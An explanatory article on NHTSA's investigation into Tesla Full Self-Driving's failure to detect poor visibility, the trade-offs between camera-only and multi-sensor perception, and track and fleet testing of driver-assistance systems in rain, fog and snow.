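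The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is investigating the failure of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) to recognise poor visibility. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. NHTSA began examining four crashes in poor visibility in October 2024 and had identified nine, one of them fatal, when it closed the first stage of the investigation in March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to the agency also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

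In June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency, Tesla began developing an update to its detection of poor visibility. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

On the same day in March, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and the document that opened it lists six more recent incidents for review. In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of them. The agency seems to have announced neither a recall nor an end to the case by early December 2026.

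NHTSA's questions to Tesla in the July letter are close to what a careful tester would ask, and none of them can be answered with an mAP score. The agency wants the maximum distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, along with the visibility or fog density if Tesla has those figures. It also wants the number of training, validation and test examples with fog, glare or dust, the counts of correct and false detections of poor visibility, and the threshold used for those detections.

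BDD100K would not help much either, because it has hardly any foggy images and no tags for glare or dust. The conditions it covers well, such as ordinary rain and darkness, are mostly outside the investigation because, according to the letter, wipers and headlights may deal with them.

The letter also lists public statements about the ODD, such as "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in reply to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A system without stated weather limits depends on detecting poor visibility itself and on the driver reacting in time. NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the warning from red to yellow and removed its sound in 2024.

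Nine crashes don't show how dangerous FSD is in fog, or whether a human would have done better. To judge either, we would need to know how many miles the cars drove in such conditions, but NHTSA's letter only requests monthly mileage by driving mode. The count may also be too low, since NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

### Cameras alone or several sensors

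Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and now relies on cameras alone. Musk has defended this by arguing that sensors can contradict each other, and that having to guess which one is right makes a car less safe. The argument has some force. Suppose that in rain a camera misses 20% of pedestrians at the distance that matters and a radar misses 30%, that they raise 2 and 5 false alarms per hour, and that they fail independently. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian misses only 6%, but it brakes for nothing about 7 times an hour. A car that waits for both to agree has few false alarms but misses 44%. Real systems combine the raw measurements in subtler ways, but they still have to trade one kind of error against the other. Cameras are also cheap, and they are the only ones of these sensors that can read a sign or the colour of a traffic light.

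The case for using several sensors depends on them failing at different times. *RainSense* (Xia et al., 2025) recorded a dummy target in real rain of measured intensity. In heavy and torrential rain, the camera images blurred and the lidar returned fewer and weaker points, while the radar signal hardly changed. This supports keeping a radar, but it also shows that a lidar is not an independent backup for a camera in a downpour. If 10% of pedestrians in the example above are hidden from both sensors, say behind parked vans, a car that brakes when either sensor detects a pedestrian misses about 12% of them instead of 6%.

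NHTSA has not ruled on this question. The defect it alleges is a late or missing warning, which a car with radar could also have. The agency has asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title alone is weak evidence, though it sounds damaging.

Most of the datasets that testers use for bad weather, including BDD100K and ACDC, contain only camera images, so they can't show whether a second sensor would detect what the camera missed. A large drop in score on rainy nights shows where a second sensor might help. To measure how much it helps, a tester needs synchronised recordings from all the sensors, such as those in nuScenes, and has to count the objects that every sensor missed.

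### Testing the whole car

Track tests include the parts of a car that a benchmark leaves out, from the tracking software to the brakes. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International describes an older test in which the American Automobile Association sprayed water at the windscreen in front of the cameras of production cars. At 56 km/h the cars hit a stationary vehicle target in 33% of the runs, and at 72 km/h lane keeping was ineffective in 69%. None of the cars warned that its performance had suffered. The spray covered only the windscreen, so the test reproduced water on the glass, which Fisher Yu named as the main interference in BDD100K's rainy recordings, but not the reduced visibility of a real storm.

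Official tests concentrate on darkness. In April 2024 NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which requires nearly all new cars and light trucks to brake automatically for pedestrians by day and in the dark. As issued, it applies from September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. The main association of car makers challenged it in court in January 2025, so the date may change. In Europe, the consumer testing programme Euro NCAP added night-time pedestrian tests to its ratings in 2018.

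A track test shows whether a car avoids a dummy at a known speed and in known light, which is far better evidence about braking than an AP score. But these tests use a few standard dummies on a dry, nearly empty track, so a car can pass them and still fail to detect a person in a crowd at a wet crossing. Subsets of a driving dataset grouped by condition are more varied, so they can suggest which situations to set up on the track.

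*Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) explains how Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, prepares for snow. Its cars have cameras, radar and lidar, with heated and automatically cleaned sensors. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Waymo combines evidence from tests on real roads, on closed courses and in simulation, and sets rules for when its cars may operate in local conditions. In practice, these rules are part of an ODD, and they allow the company to take a car off the road in weather that it has not yet tested.

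Waymo's post is the company's description of its own work, and it gives no detection distance, failure rate or snowfall limit. Its only figure on winter driving is "tens of thousands of miles" in snow. American drivers have roughly two police-reported crashes per million miles, so a human would probably have no police-reported crash in 50,000 miles. Waymo's miles in snow can reveal problems and supply training data, but they are far too few to compare crash rates. The argument for winter safety must therefore rely on the track tests and simulations, and the post doesn't report how well either predicts performance on real icy streets.
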